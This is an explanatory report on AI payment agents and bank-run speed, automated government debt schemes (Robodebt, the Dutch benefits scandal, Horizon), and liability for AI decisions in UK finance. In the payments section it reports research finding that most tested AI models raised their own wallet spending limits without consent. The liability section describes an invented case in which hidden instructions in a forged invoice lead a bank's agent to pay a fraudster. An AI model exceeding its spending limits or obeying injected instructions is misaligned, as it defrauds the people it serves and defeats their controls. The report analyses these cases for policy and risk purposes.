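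Stablecoins are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and backs with bank deposits and short-term government debt. A US law passed in July 2025 forbids issuers from paying interest on them, so an agent seeking yield has little reason to hold them for long unless someone else, such as a crypto exchange, offers a reward. Stablecoins are useful to agents because they can be transferred at night and on weekends.

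### How fast a bank can run out of cash

In a bank run, customers withdraw money so fast that the bank cannot meet the withdrawals from its cash and liquid assets. A depositor may join one even if she thinks the bank is sound, because those who leave early get all their money and those who leave late may lose whatever deposit insurance doesn't cover. If the bank can't borrow, the time it has is

time to exhaustion = liquid assets / hourly outflow.

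With £20 billion of liquid assets, the bank lasts 20 hours at an outflow of £1 billion an hour and four hours at £5 billion.

The international liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets to cover its net outflows over a 30-day stress. A bank that just meets this requirement with £20 billion can lose an average of £28 million an hour over that period. The two outflows in the example are 36 and 180 times as fast. The rule also sets the share of each type of deposit assumed to leave, such as 10% of less stable household deposits and 40% of many uninsured company deposits. If all £100 billion of deposits were in the 10% category, the assumed outflow would be £10 billion. The bank would then hold twice the required amount, but at the faster rate it would still run out in four hours.

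The run on Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, shows how fast people can already move money. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Venture capital firms told the companies they had invested in to withdraw their money. On 9 March customers took out $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected them to take another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that 94% of deposits were uninsured and that the bank had not prepared enough collateral to borrow from the central bank. US rules had also exempted the bank from the liquidity coverage ratio.

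If customers withdrew most of the $42 billion within ten hours, the outflow was about $4 billion an hour, close to the faster of the two examples. Agents would therefore raise the top speed of a run less than people tend to assume. But they would remove the hours customers spend hearing the news, deciding and sleeping, and they could bring in households outside investor networks.

Claims about even faster runs need checking against the volumes that payment systems handle. Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* quotes the economist Simon Johnson telling a US congressional subcommittee that deposits could disappear in "seconds, not minutes". If households move £5,000 each, withdrawing even £5 billion in an hour takes a million payments. The UK's Faster Payments system carried roughly five billion payments in 2024, an average of under 600,000 an hour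 across all banks. Companies are a greater danger because 5,000 transfers of £1 million move the same amount.

A run can also spread to the places where agents might send the money. The issuer of the stablecoin USDC had $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank, and the coin traded below 90 cents the weekend after the bank failed. It recovered after the US government promised to protect all the bank's depositors.

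### The warnings of November 2026

Barr, who had led the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, returned to the subject in Milan on 16 November 2026, in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*. He argued that customers have until now had to order each transfer themselves, while an agent could detect a difference in yields or a sign of instability and move the money at once. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), if many customers used similar agents, runs could unfold within minutes, before banks could manage their cash or regulators could step in. Barr spoke for himself and not for the Federal Reserve Board, and described himself as an optimist about AI in the long run.

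He also said that large banks already report AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the bank can confirm neither that the agent is genuine nor that the customer agreed. He named no banks and gave no number of incidents. The Federal Reserve's survey for its latest stability report also provides little evidence about runs. In that survey, 87% of contacts cited AI as a salient risk, but they pointed to cyberattacks, complicated AI financing and a fall in AI shares, CNA reported.

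Three days later, Chia gave a similar warning at the Singapore FinTech Festival. According to Sada El-Balad's *سنغافورة تحذر من مخاطر مالية جديدة مع توسع استخدام وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي*, he said that financial institutions may need to limit agents' transactions to manage liquidity risk, and that regulators should study how faster movements of money could affect financial stability. In The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, he says that the use of agents is at an early stage but could grow rapidly.

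In 2022 Singapore's banks agreed to a default ceiling of S$5,000 on online transfers and a "kill switch" with which customers can suspend their own accounts, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore banks to roll out more anti-scam moves including self-service ‘kill switch’* (2022). The measures followed a phishing scam that cost customers of one bank at least S$8.5 million. A ceiling meant to stop fraud also slows a bank run. If the £30 billion in the example belongs to two million customers whose agents may each move £5,000 a day, they can withdraw at most £10 billion a day, so the bank's £20 billion lasts at least two days instead of four hours.

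The ceiling also has drawbacks. An agent that needs three days to empty an account has reason to start withdrawing on weaker evidence that the bank is in trouble, much as traders rush to sell before a trading halt. And a company that has to pay £2 million in wages can't operate under a £5,000 ceiling, yet it was company withdrawals that brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

### How an agent proves that it may pay

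The crudest way to give an agent access to a bank account is to hand over the customer's password. The bank then sees an ordinary login and may not know an agent is involved. Chia advised against this because there is not yet enough assurance that agents will act safely and stay within their instructions. JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted outside agents, and some banks are changing their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do, according to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money*.

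Newer protocols try to give the agent authority of its own. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, the customer signs a digital "mandate" with a cryptographic key. If she is present, she approves the purchase herself by signing for the exact item and price. If she is away, she signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent can buy whatever meets them. The agent is then on the fourth rung of the ladder, acting within limits. The card network and the bank receive a separate record showing that an agent took part. The signature proves what the customer agreed to, but not that the agent understood it.

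Under Coinbase's x402 protocol, an agent needs only control of a digital wallet to make a payment. A website replies to the agent's request with a price, the wallet signs a stablecoin payment for that amount, and the website checks the payment and delivers. Any spending limit therefore has to be set in the wallet. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten* reported that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine out of ten AI models they tested could raise their own spending limits on wallets from the stablecoin company Circle without a person's consent. A limit is much more reliable if the bank enforces it and the agent can't edit it.

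Barr asked for strict authentication, explicit proof of consent for each action, technical limits on what an agent can do, and rules that make agents respect norms and values. Requiring consent for each action would stop most automatic saving, because the customer would again have to approve every transfer. It would also restore the human delay that slows a run. Chia's approach allows agents more autonomy, with stronger controls on those that have more discretion.

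MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks make on people. It builds on a white paper that MAS and the industry published in July 2026. Banks would use the protocol to learn who an agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. The bank would then decide what the agent may do and give it a separate secure channel. Because this channel separates agents from people, the bank could slow the agents during a run without locking out a customer who needs to pay her rent. Companies also have their own schemes. Blockhead's *Singapore's MetaComp rolls out AI agent governance framework for financial institutions* (2026) describes one from April that follows an agent from deployment to retirement.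 If every supplier creates its own scheme, banks will have to support dozens of incompatible proofs of identity.

MAS will also test agents in payments and company treasury management. In the treasury test, a company sets its agent's mandate. The agent monitors the company's cash and upcoming bills, decides when and where to move money, and carries out permitted transfers in tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits recorded as digital tokens. The bank sets the terms on which it accepts each instruction.

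### How much agents pay today

The available counts are weak evidence about deposits. BTC-ECHO cites a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million x402 payments triggered by AI systems, mostly tiny sums for computing power or access to AI models. Even at an average of a dollar each, which is probably too high, they would total about 0.3% of the money withdrawn from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. Meta's Muse, an agent that can make reservations and purchases, passed 10 million downloads within about two months of its launch in September 2026, but the download count doesn't show whether anyone has given it access to a bank account.

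Payment companies are still mostly demonstrating AI agents. In November 2026 Mastercard showed an agent finding and paying for coffee beans in Singapore. The payment company AXS said it was working with Mastercard and Visa on bill payments by agents, with no launch date. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Pay for goods or bills with an AI agent* think adoption may take years. Deposit repricing on the scale of the £100 billion example is therefore still a forecast.

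### Could agents make banks safer?

AI agents could remove one of the main reasons for bank runs by spreading each customer's money across several banks so that all of it is insured. UK deposit insurance covers £120,000 per customer at each bank, so a company with £1.2 million could insure all of it by keeping £120,000 at each of ten banks. Managing that many accounts is tedious for a person, but an agent could do it automatically. If Silicon Valley Bank's customers had spread their deposits this way, few would have had much reason to rush to withdraw them.

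A fully insured depositor has no reason to care whether the bank is sound. In the 1980s, US brokers split large sums into insured amounts and placed them with the savings and loan associations that paid the most, some of which were already insolvent. Agents that rank accounts by interest rate could do the same for every depositor, with the insurance fund covering the losses.

Agents could discipline a weak bank only by moving money that its owners could lose if the bank failed. Silicon Valley Bank's accounts for the end of 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity, and most depositors did nothing. Agents that read the accounts might have withdrawn money gradually. If depositors withdraw £30 billion over six months, a bank loses about £1.2 billion a week and has time to raise capital or cut its risks.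 If all the agents use the same model and the same threshold, they start withdrawing the £30 billion on the day the bank publishes its accounts.

Software may also be less prone to sudden withdrawals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes experiments in which agents built on language models behaved more steadily than Q-learning agents, which often learned to withdraw early together. The language models' withdrawals rose smoothly as assets became harder to sell, though their behaviour as a group was less predictable.

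An agent that doesn't panic may still withdraw money over a rumour it correctly judges to be false, because other depositors may believe the rumour and cause the bank to fail by withdrawing theirs. Suppose a company has £200,000 above the insurance limit and would lose £20,000 of it if the bank failed. If moving the money costs £200, the company should leave once it puts the chance of failure above 1%. If an agent can move the money for £1, the threshold falls to one in 20,000, and the chance that other depositors believe the rumour may well be higher than that. Similarly, in the trading experiments, language models guided to maximise profit often followed the crowd when doing so was profitable. An agent that serves its owner faithfully can therefore make the bank less stable, unless moving money has a cost or the owner has nothing to lose by staying.

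Banks can use agents as well. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested ChatGPT's reasoning model on simulated payment problems in which cash ran short and payments competed for it. They looked at whether it could keep a safety buffer, put urgent payments first and balance paying quickly against conserving cash. Such an agent might help a bank manage a brief cash shortage, but it cannot pay out cash that the bank doesn't have. The bank can get more cash by borrowing from the central bank. If it has prepared enough collateral to borrow another £20 billion, it can meet withdrawals for eight hours instead of four, provided that the central bank is open when customers withdraw their money.

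## Automated public administration: what past failures show

A customer who distrusts her bank can move her money, but she can't choose a different tax office. If a public agency wrongly decides that she owes it money, she has to persuade the agency, appeal or pay. No competitor will win her business by making fewer mistakes, so errors in public administration can last a long time.

Australia, the Netherlands and the UK have each investigated a case in which a public body relied on software while pursuing thousands of people for money they didn't owe, or for far more than they owed. The Australian system did a simple calculation, the Dutch one produced a risk score and the British one was accounting software. None was an AI agent, so the cases are evidence of how institutions fail when they trust automated results, but not of how modern AI would behave.

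### Robodebt and income averaging

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned. From 2015 to 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt compared these reports with the tax office's yearly income figures to find people who had under-reported. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any amount above what the person had reported for a fortnight as undeclared income. Recipients who could not show otherwise received a demand for repayment.

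Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and correctly reports an income of zero. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Assume a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$600, but someone earning A$1,000 would get only A$150. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights without work, and she gets a bill for A$5,850 although she followed every rule.

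The method can also miss real overpayments. If she had claimed all year and reported only half her wages while working, the average would have matched her reports in those fortnights. Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes. The Royal Commission's expert on averaging pointed out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

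An Australian Senate inquiry estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and that the Royal Commission was confident there had been other such deaths. The Commission found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

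Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. In April 2017 he concluded that the scheme followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people. It recommended no prosecutions, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions.

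Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a tribunal rejected averaging in many cases. But the tribunal generally did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily use them. The Royal Commission criticised four oversight bodies, including the tribunal and the Ombudsman, as ineffective, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

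The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method were unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and cut the debts to zero, and the prime minister apologised (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). The government took about five years from the first legal warning to make these corrections.

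### The Dutch benefits scandal and Horizon

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their claims later. Suppose a family's childcare cost €15,000, of which the state paid €13,000 and the family owed €2,000. If the parents could document only €1,500 of their share, the authority could reclaim the whole €13,000. For years the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law. Michiel van Nispen, who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, quoted a mother whom the authority had told to repay €125,000 (*Speech Michiel van Nispen*, 2024).

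A risk score helped staff choose which claims to check. The model was trained on past applications, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores. The score could lead an official to check the wrong family, but the strict recovery rule made a missing receipt financially ruinous. A fairer model would therefore have affected which families were harmed more than how severe the harm was.

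By 2024 the Dutch authorities had recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims. The lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2024), published the broader inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), which concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to both. The inquiry covered government policy against benefit fraud from 1992 to 2021, so its findings concern far more than one model.

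The British Post Office introduced its accounting system, Horizon, in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of its branches, and their cash had to match Horizon's figures. If a fault recorded a £2,000 delivery of cash twice, the branch appeared to be missing £2,000. The Post Office told subpostmasters to cover such shortfalls with their own money, and in many cases it prosecuted them itself.

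According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, the public inquiry found that the authorities had prosecuted and convicted about 1,000 people, and that about 10,000 were eligible to claim compensation. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, thought there was a real possibility that the scandal had caused 13 suicides. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reported that some 236 people went to prison.

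The three cases differ most in how well the people who could see the error were hidden from those it harmed.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule | Officials designed it and ministers approved it | Parliament passed the law, and the tax authority and courts read it strictly | The Post Office wrote the contracts, and Fujitsu supplied the software |
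| What the person had to prove | Her pay in each fortnight, up to several years back | That she had paid her full share of the childcare | That she had neither lost nor taken the money |
| Who could see the error | Government lawyers, from 2014 | A lawyer inside the tax authority, by 2017 | Fujitsu staff and some Post Office employees |
| Time until correction began | About four years from launch | At least five years, until a court ruling in 2019 | Twenty years, until a High Court ruling in 2019 |

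Taxpayers paid for most of the correction in all three countries. Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.5 billion. Instead it cost the agencies A$971 million, and the first settlement added A$112 million in compensation, according to Nicola Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. The Dutch bill is several billion euros.

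British taxpayers have paid more than £1.5 billion in redress, on top of the £100 million the Post Office spent fighting subpostmasters in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*. A Fujitsu executive told Parliament in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute, but more than two years later it had paid nothing.

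### When people have to disprove a debt

The Australian department had the power to demand payslips and bank records itself. Community Legal Centres Australia explains that the department instead made recipients find these documents, which were several years old. This shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients and changed the department's incentive to be accurate.

Let D be the size of a claimed debt, p the probability that the debt is real, u the share of wrongly accused people who pay anyway and c the cost of sending the claim. If everyone who really owes the money pays, the agency receives on average

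D × (p + (1 − p) × u) − c.

Suppose an agency sends letters that each claim a debt of A$2,000, and only a fifth of the claims are correct. Everyone who owes the debt pays, as do 60% of those wrongly accused. If each letter costs A$2, the agency makes an average of A$1,358 per letter. If an officer first investigates every case at a cost of A$100 and drops the false claims, the agency makes about A$300 per case. A bank loses money when it approves a bad loan, so it has a reason to look for the mistake. This agency makes more money from false claims than from correct ones, until a court makes it pay the money back.

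When letters cost little to send, weaker cases also become worth pursuing. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which tax and benefit records disagreed. Those files had probably yielded most of the overpayments, according to passages of the Royal Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Automation let the department pursue hundreds of thousands of the remaining discrepancies, although a discrepancy alone did not prove that anyone owed money.

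Horizon shows how a mostly accurate system can mislead a court. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit accounts every month and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 1,000, or 120 a year. If real theft causes another 60, two thirds of all shortfalls are false even though the software is right about 99.9% of accounts. English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the subpostmasters could not examine the data that might have provided it. Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry* reported Williams's finding that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

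### AI in government offices now

Tax and benefits agencies have started to use AI agents, but mostly for internal work. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) listed two agentic tools in a January 2026 inventory, and neither was in use yet. One checks the code behind the agency's cloud systems, and the other decides where to send scanned letters from taxpayers, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*.

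Older kinds of AI already influence which taxpayers the IRS investigates. The agency's models score millions of returns for the risk of errors or fraud, and generative AI drafts document requests for a tax officer to review, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026). Published counts of the agency's AI uses range from 61 to 225 because the inventories cover different dates and include different things, so the counts are weak evidence of how fast use is growing.

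The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and hopes that AI will make up for the lost staff. Its chief now wants an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, 2026). But the cuts also removed people who build and check AI. One official told government auditors that the agency might shelve a model that picks returns for audit because nobody would be left to do the audits (FedScoop, *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*, 2026).

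The IRS's inspector general examined five of the systems that help choose whom to investigate. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). IRS teams said they had done the checks, and the audit doesn't show that the systems make bad selections. But a taxpayer who wanted to challenge a selection would have little documentation to use as evidence.

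A more worrying example is Australia's tool for sorting older people into funding levels for care, which human assessors have had to use since November 2025. The assessor visits the person and records the answers, but the tool sets the level and the assessor cannot override it, which in effect inverts human approval. Some people whose health had worsened got lower levels of support, and the department received 834 requests for internal review within months, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

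Independently audited successes are hard to find. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it to recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. The claim is plausible because banks use similar methods, but the department calculated the figure itself, and the figure doesn't account for any innocent people whose payments were delayed. Albania announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would take over decisions on public tenders. Supporters hope that software will be harder to bribe than officials, but the announcement isn't evidence that it will be, since people still choose the criteria and the data.

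### Which safeguards governments have adopted

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it called for a consistent legal framework with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decision systems.

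According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out the recommendations on how officials brief ministers and deal with the Ombudsman. Those recommendations directly address the deception in the Robodebt case. The government has been slower to act on the recommendations on automation. In mid-2026, three years after the report, it had only just given the Attorney-General the job of developing the legal framework. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that a review of 23 agencies that may automate decisions found only four that disclosed doing so. In September 2026 an independent member of parliament introduced a bill that would require risk assessments and explanations, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

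Another law, a disability insurance reform passed in August 2026, expands automation by allowing computers to make "evaluative determinations", which are decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that such decisions would be harder to review. The reform passed amid a dispute over automation, which *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) describes. The upper house did vote to let care assessors override their tool, but the lower house had not yet agreed when iTnews reported on the vote.

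The Dutch government opened a public register of its algorithms in 2022. The court's 2019 decision to end the all-or-nothing rule probably protects parents more than the register does, because it limits the damage when an official or a model is wrong.

In Britain, a 2024 act of Parliament overturned Horizon convictions as a group, so victims no longer had to win individual appeals. By early 2026 the government had quashed 611 convictions under the act and paid about £1.44 billion in redress, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). STV News' *At least 13 postmasters may have taken their own lives* reports that Williams recommended a permanent public body to run compensation schemes. In 2025 the government also asked for views on whether courts should still presume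 that computer evidence is reliable.

### Would better systems have prevented the harm?

Better data would have prevented most of Robodebt's false debts. In 2018, Australian employers began reporting wages to the tax office every payday. Those figures could have been used, without AI, to show that the woman in the example earned nothing while she was claiming benefits. The same comparison could also identify people whose benefits were too low, if the government chose to look for them.

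A faster system applying the same averaging rule would have sent the false bills sooner. A modern AI model might well have detected that the rule conflicted with the law, but the department's lawyers had noticed this too, and their warning did not reach the ministers who approved the scheme. An AI warning would have helped only if it had gone to someone outside the chain of officials who wanted the savings.

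AI could also help people defend themselves. The Australian tax office and benefits agency expect citizens to deal with them through their own agents, according to Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026). An agent that finds old payslips and writes an appeal could reduce the share of wrongly accused people who pay, though people without agents would still be easy targets. If the share who pay fell from 60% to 10% in the earlier example, the agency's gain per letter would drop from A$1,358 to A$558, and careful checking would look less expensive by comparison.

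Greater accuracy makes the remaining errors harder to see. If a system wrongly accuses 40% of 400,000 people, the 160,000 victims can compare letters, call journalists and join a class action. If it wrongly accuses 1%, there are only 4,000 victims, and each faces officials who know that the system is nearly always right. Robodebt's errors were so common that they caused an outcry within months of the full launch, while Horizon's were rarer and took two decades to establish. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two cases differ in many other ways.

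An agency could measure such errors by fully investigating a random sample of its claims and gathering the evidence itself. With an error rate of 40%, a sample of 100 claims would be enough to reveal the problem. With a rate of 1%, a sample that size would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing no errors, and the agency would need to investigate about 1,000 claims to find ten.

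## Who answers for an AI decision in a financial firm

UK firms remain accountable for what their software does, but whether a customer can hold them accountable depends on what she can prove and against whom.

Two invented cases show why it can be hard to decide who answers for an AI decision. A bakery owner, who is a sole trader, lets her bank's AI payment agent pay her existing suppliers up to £20,000 a month. A fraudster emails a forged invoice with instructions to the agent hidden in the text, and the agent adds him as a supplier and sends him £18,000. In the same month, the bank's lending model rejects her application for a £40,000 loan to buy an oven because it has matched her to the record of a bankrupt person with the same name. A software company supplied both systems and built the agent on another company's language model.

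### From the customer to the model developer

The owner has a fairly strong claim over the transfer. Britain's payment regulations require banks to refund consumers and very small businesses for payments they did not authorise. If she denies authorising this one, the bank must prove that she did, and a record that someone used her login is not necessarily enough. The bank may argue that by authorising the agent she authorised everything it did. Her best answer is that the agent's mandate covers only existing suppliers.

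Her position would be weaker if she had given her password to an outside company's agent, because the bank could call her careless. Foveal Risk Advisory raised this problem in its response to the draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. Foveal objected that the draft treated human oversight as a matter of internal control and left open what happens to a customer's payment rights when an agent acts without authority.

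The loan refusal is harder to challenge, because nobody has a right to a loan. The owner would have to show that the bank used false data, discriminated unlawfully or broke a lending rule, and she can see neither the model nor other applicants' results. She may also gain little by winning. The oven would have added £3,000 to her yearly profit and the loan would have cost £2,670 in interest, so the refusal costs her £330 in the first year, and hardly anyone would sue over that. If the same fault costs 5,000 businesses £330 each, they lose £1.65 million in total, and probably only a regulator or a group action would pursue it.

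A regulator investigating a bank has to show that the bank broke a rule, for example by failing to control its systems, but doesn't need to find the engineer who made the mistake. Often the difficulty is that nobody at the bank was clearly in charge. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA found some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. Staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged, and governance added later left gaps in accountability.

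Punishing a senior manager takes more proof than punishing the firm. The regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. If the technology chief chose an AI agent and the head of payments set its limits, each could point to the other's role, and both could point out that the risk department approved the agent.

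The bank can try to recover its losses from the software supplier, but it has to prove a breach of contract, and contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a bank that pays £500,000 a year for the software and refunds 100 customers £18,000 each would recover at most about £500,000 of the £1.8 million. The owner usually has no contract with the supplier, and English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses between strangers.

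To hold the model's developer responsible, someone would have to prove that a defect in the model, rather than the supplier's instructions or the permissions the bank gave the agent, caused the payment. The evidence is in the logs of the developer, the supplier and the bank. According to the Financial Stability Board's draft, some large banks ask suppliers for indemnities (promises to cover certain losses) when they can't get enough information about a system. The Board calls such substitutes sub-optimal, and they don't help a customer find out what went wrong.

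### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and can bind the principal to a contract. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites the view of Duke law professor Deborah DeMott that AI software can't legally be an agent. It can't agree to anything, owe loyalty or pay damages.

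A clerk who sends £18,000 of the firm's money to a friend can lose his job, his savings and his freedom. That threat keeps most clerks honest, and there is no equivalent for software. But a company can sometimes escape liability for a human agent who exceeded his authority, if the other party had no good reason to think he was authorised. The company would find this harder to argue about software, because the law treats software as a tool the company uses.

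Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced fare for bereaved travellers after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for what it said. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about C$800. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it follows the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what its website tells people.

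Better Markets also cites a lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth, in which families claim that the company used an AI model with a 90% error rate to deny care to elderly patients. The alleged error rate is based only on denials that patients appealed, which the complaint puts at about 0.2% of the total. If these figures are right, 18 of every 10,000 denials were shown to be wrong, and nobody has tested 9,980 of them. A court has let the case proceed and ordered the company to give the families' lawyers access to the algorithm.

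### Three ways to assign the loss

Courts have so far mostly treated AI as the firm's tool, so the firm answers for the harm as if its own staff had caused it, but the customer may still have to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, the firm pays whether or not it was careless. Better Markets expects US courts to adopt something close to strict liability, especially after a major failure. A third option is to presume the firm was at fault unless its records show that it took proper care.

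The choice of liability rule affects how much firms spend on preventing errors. Suppose a bank could pay £50,000 a year for a check that would stop ten bad payments of £18,000 each, or £180,000 of harm. If customers have to prove carelessness and only one in five succeeds, the check saves the bank £36,000 in compensation, which is less than the check costs. Under strict liability, it saves the full £180,000. If the bank is presumed to be at fault but can clear itself in a third of cases, the check saves £120,000.

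Strict liability also makes the bank pay for errors that no sensible precaution would have prevented, so the bank may raise its fees or refuse to offer agents to small businesses. A presumption avoids this but can reward firms more for keeping good records than for making good decisions. Devin, an individual respondent to the FSB's consultation, proposed a narrower rule that would require firms to hold evidence that relying on the AI for each important decision was justified at the time. Minor uses, such as administrative support, would not carry the same burden.

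Lawmakers have tried presumptions before and dropped them. A 2013 British law would have made senior bankers liable for rule-breaking in their area unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament replaced the presumption in 2016, before it took effect. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting courts presume, in some cases, that the fault of an AI provider or user had caused the harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so the bakery's owner could not use it in either of her cases.

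Some harms involve several firms that each control only part of the system. Better Markets suggests joint liability, under which the customer can claim the whole sum from any responsible company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. The customer would not have to work out whose error it was. Joint liability would also push AI developers to monitor how banks use their models, or to stop selling to banks.

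### What Britain, the United States and the EU require

Britain's senior managers rules have applied to banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so that regulators know whom to ask when something goes wrong. The best precedent for AI is a software failure at TSB in 2018, when the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system and many customers could not use their accounts for days or weeks. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready without making sure that it was. Many UK firms now oversee AI from outside suppliers mainly by relying on the suppliers' assurances, so some of their managers could face similar penalties.

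The FCA proposed no new rules for AI in October 2026. According to the National Law Review, the FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, and to seek expertise where they need it. A manager therefore has to guess how much understanding is reasonable for a system that even its developer can't fully explain.

US regulators have moved in the other direction. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review of a model by experts with enough independence and influence to get it changed. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that refuses a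 loan, but not the agent that paid the fraudster. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance to uses it was never meant for. She also wants to simplify the guidance on outside suppliers so that it does not hold back innovation. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The notice also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

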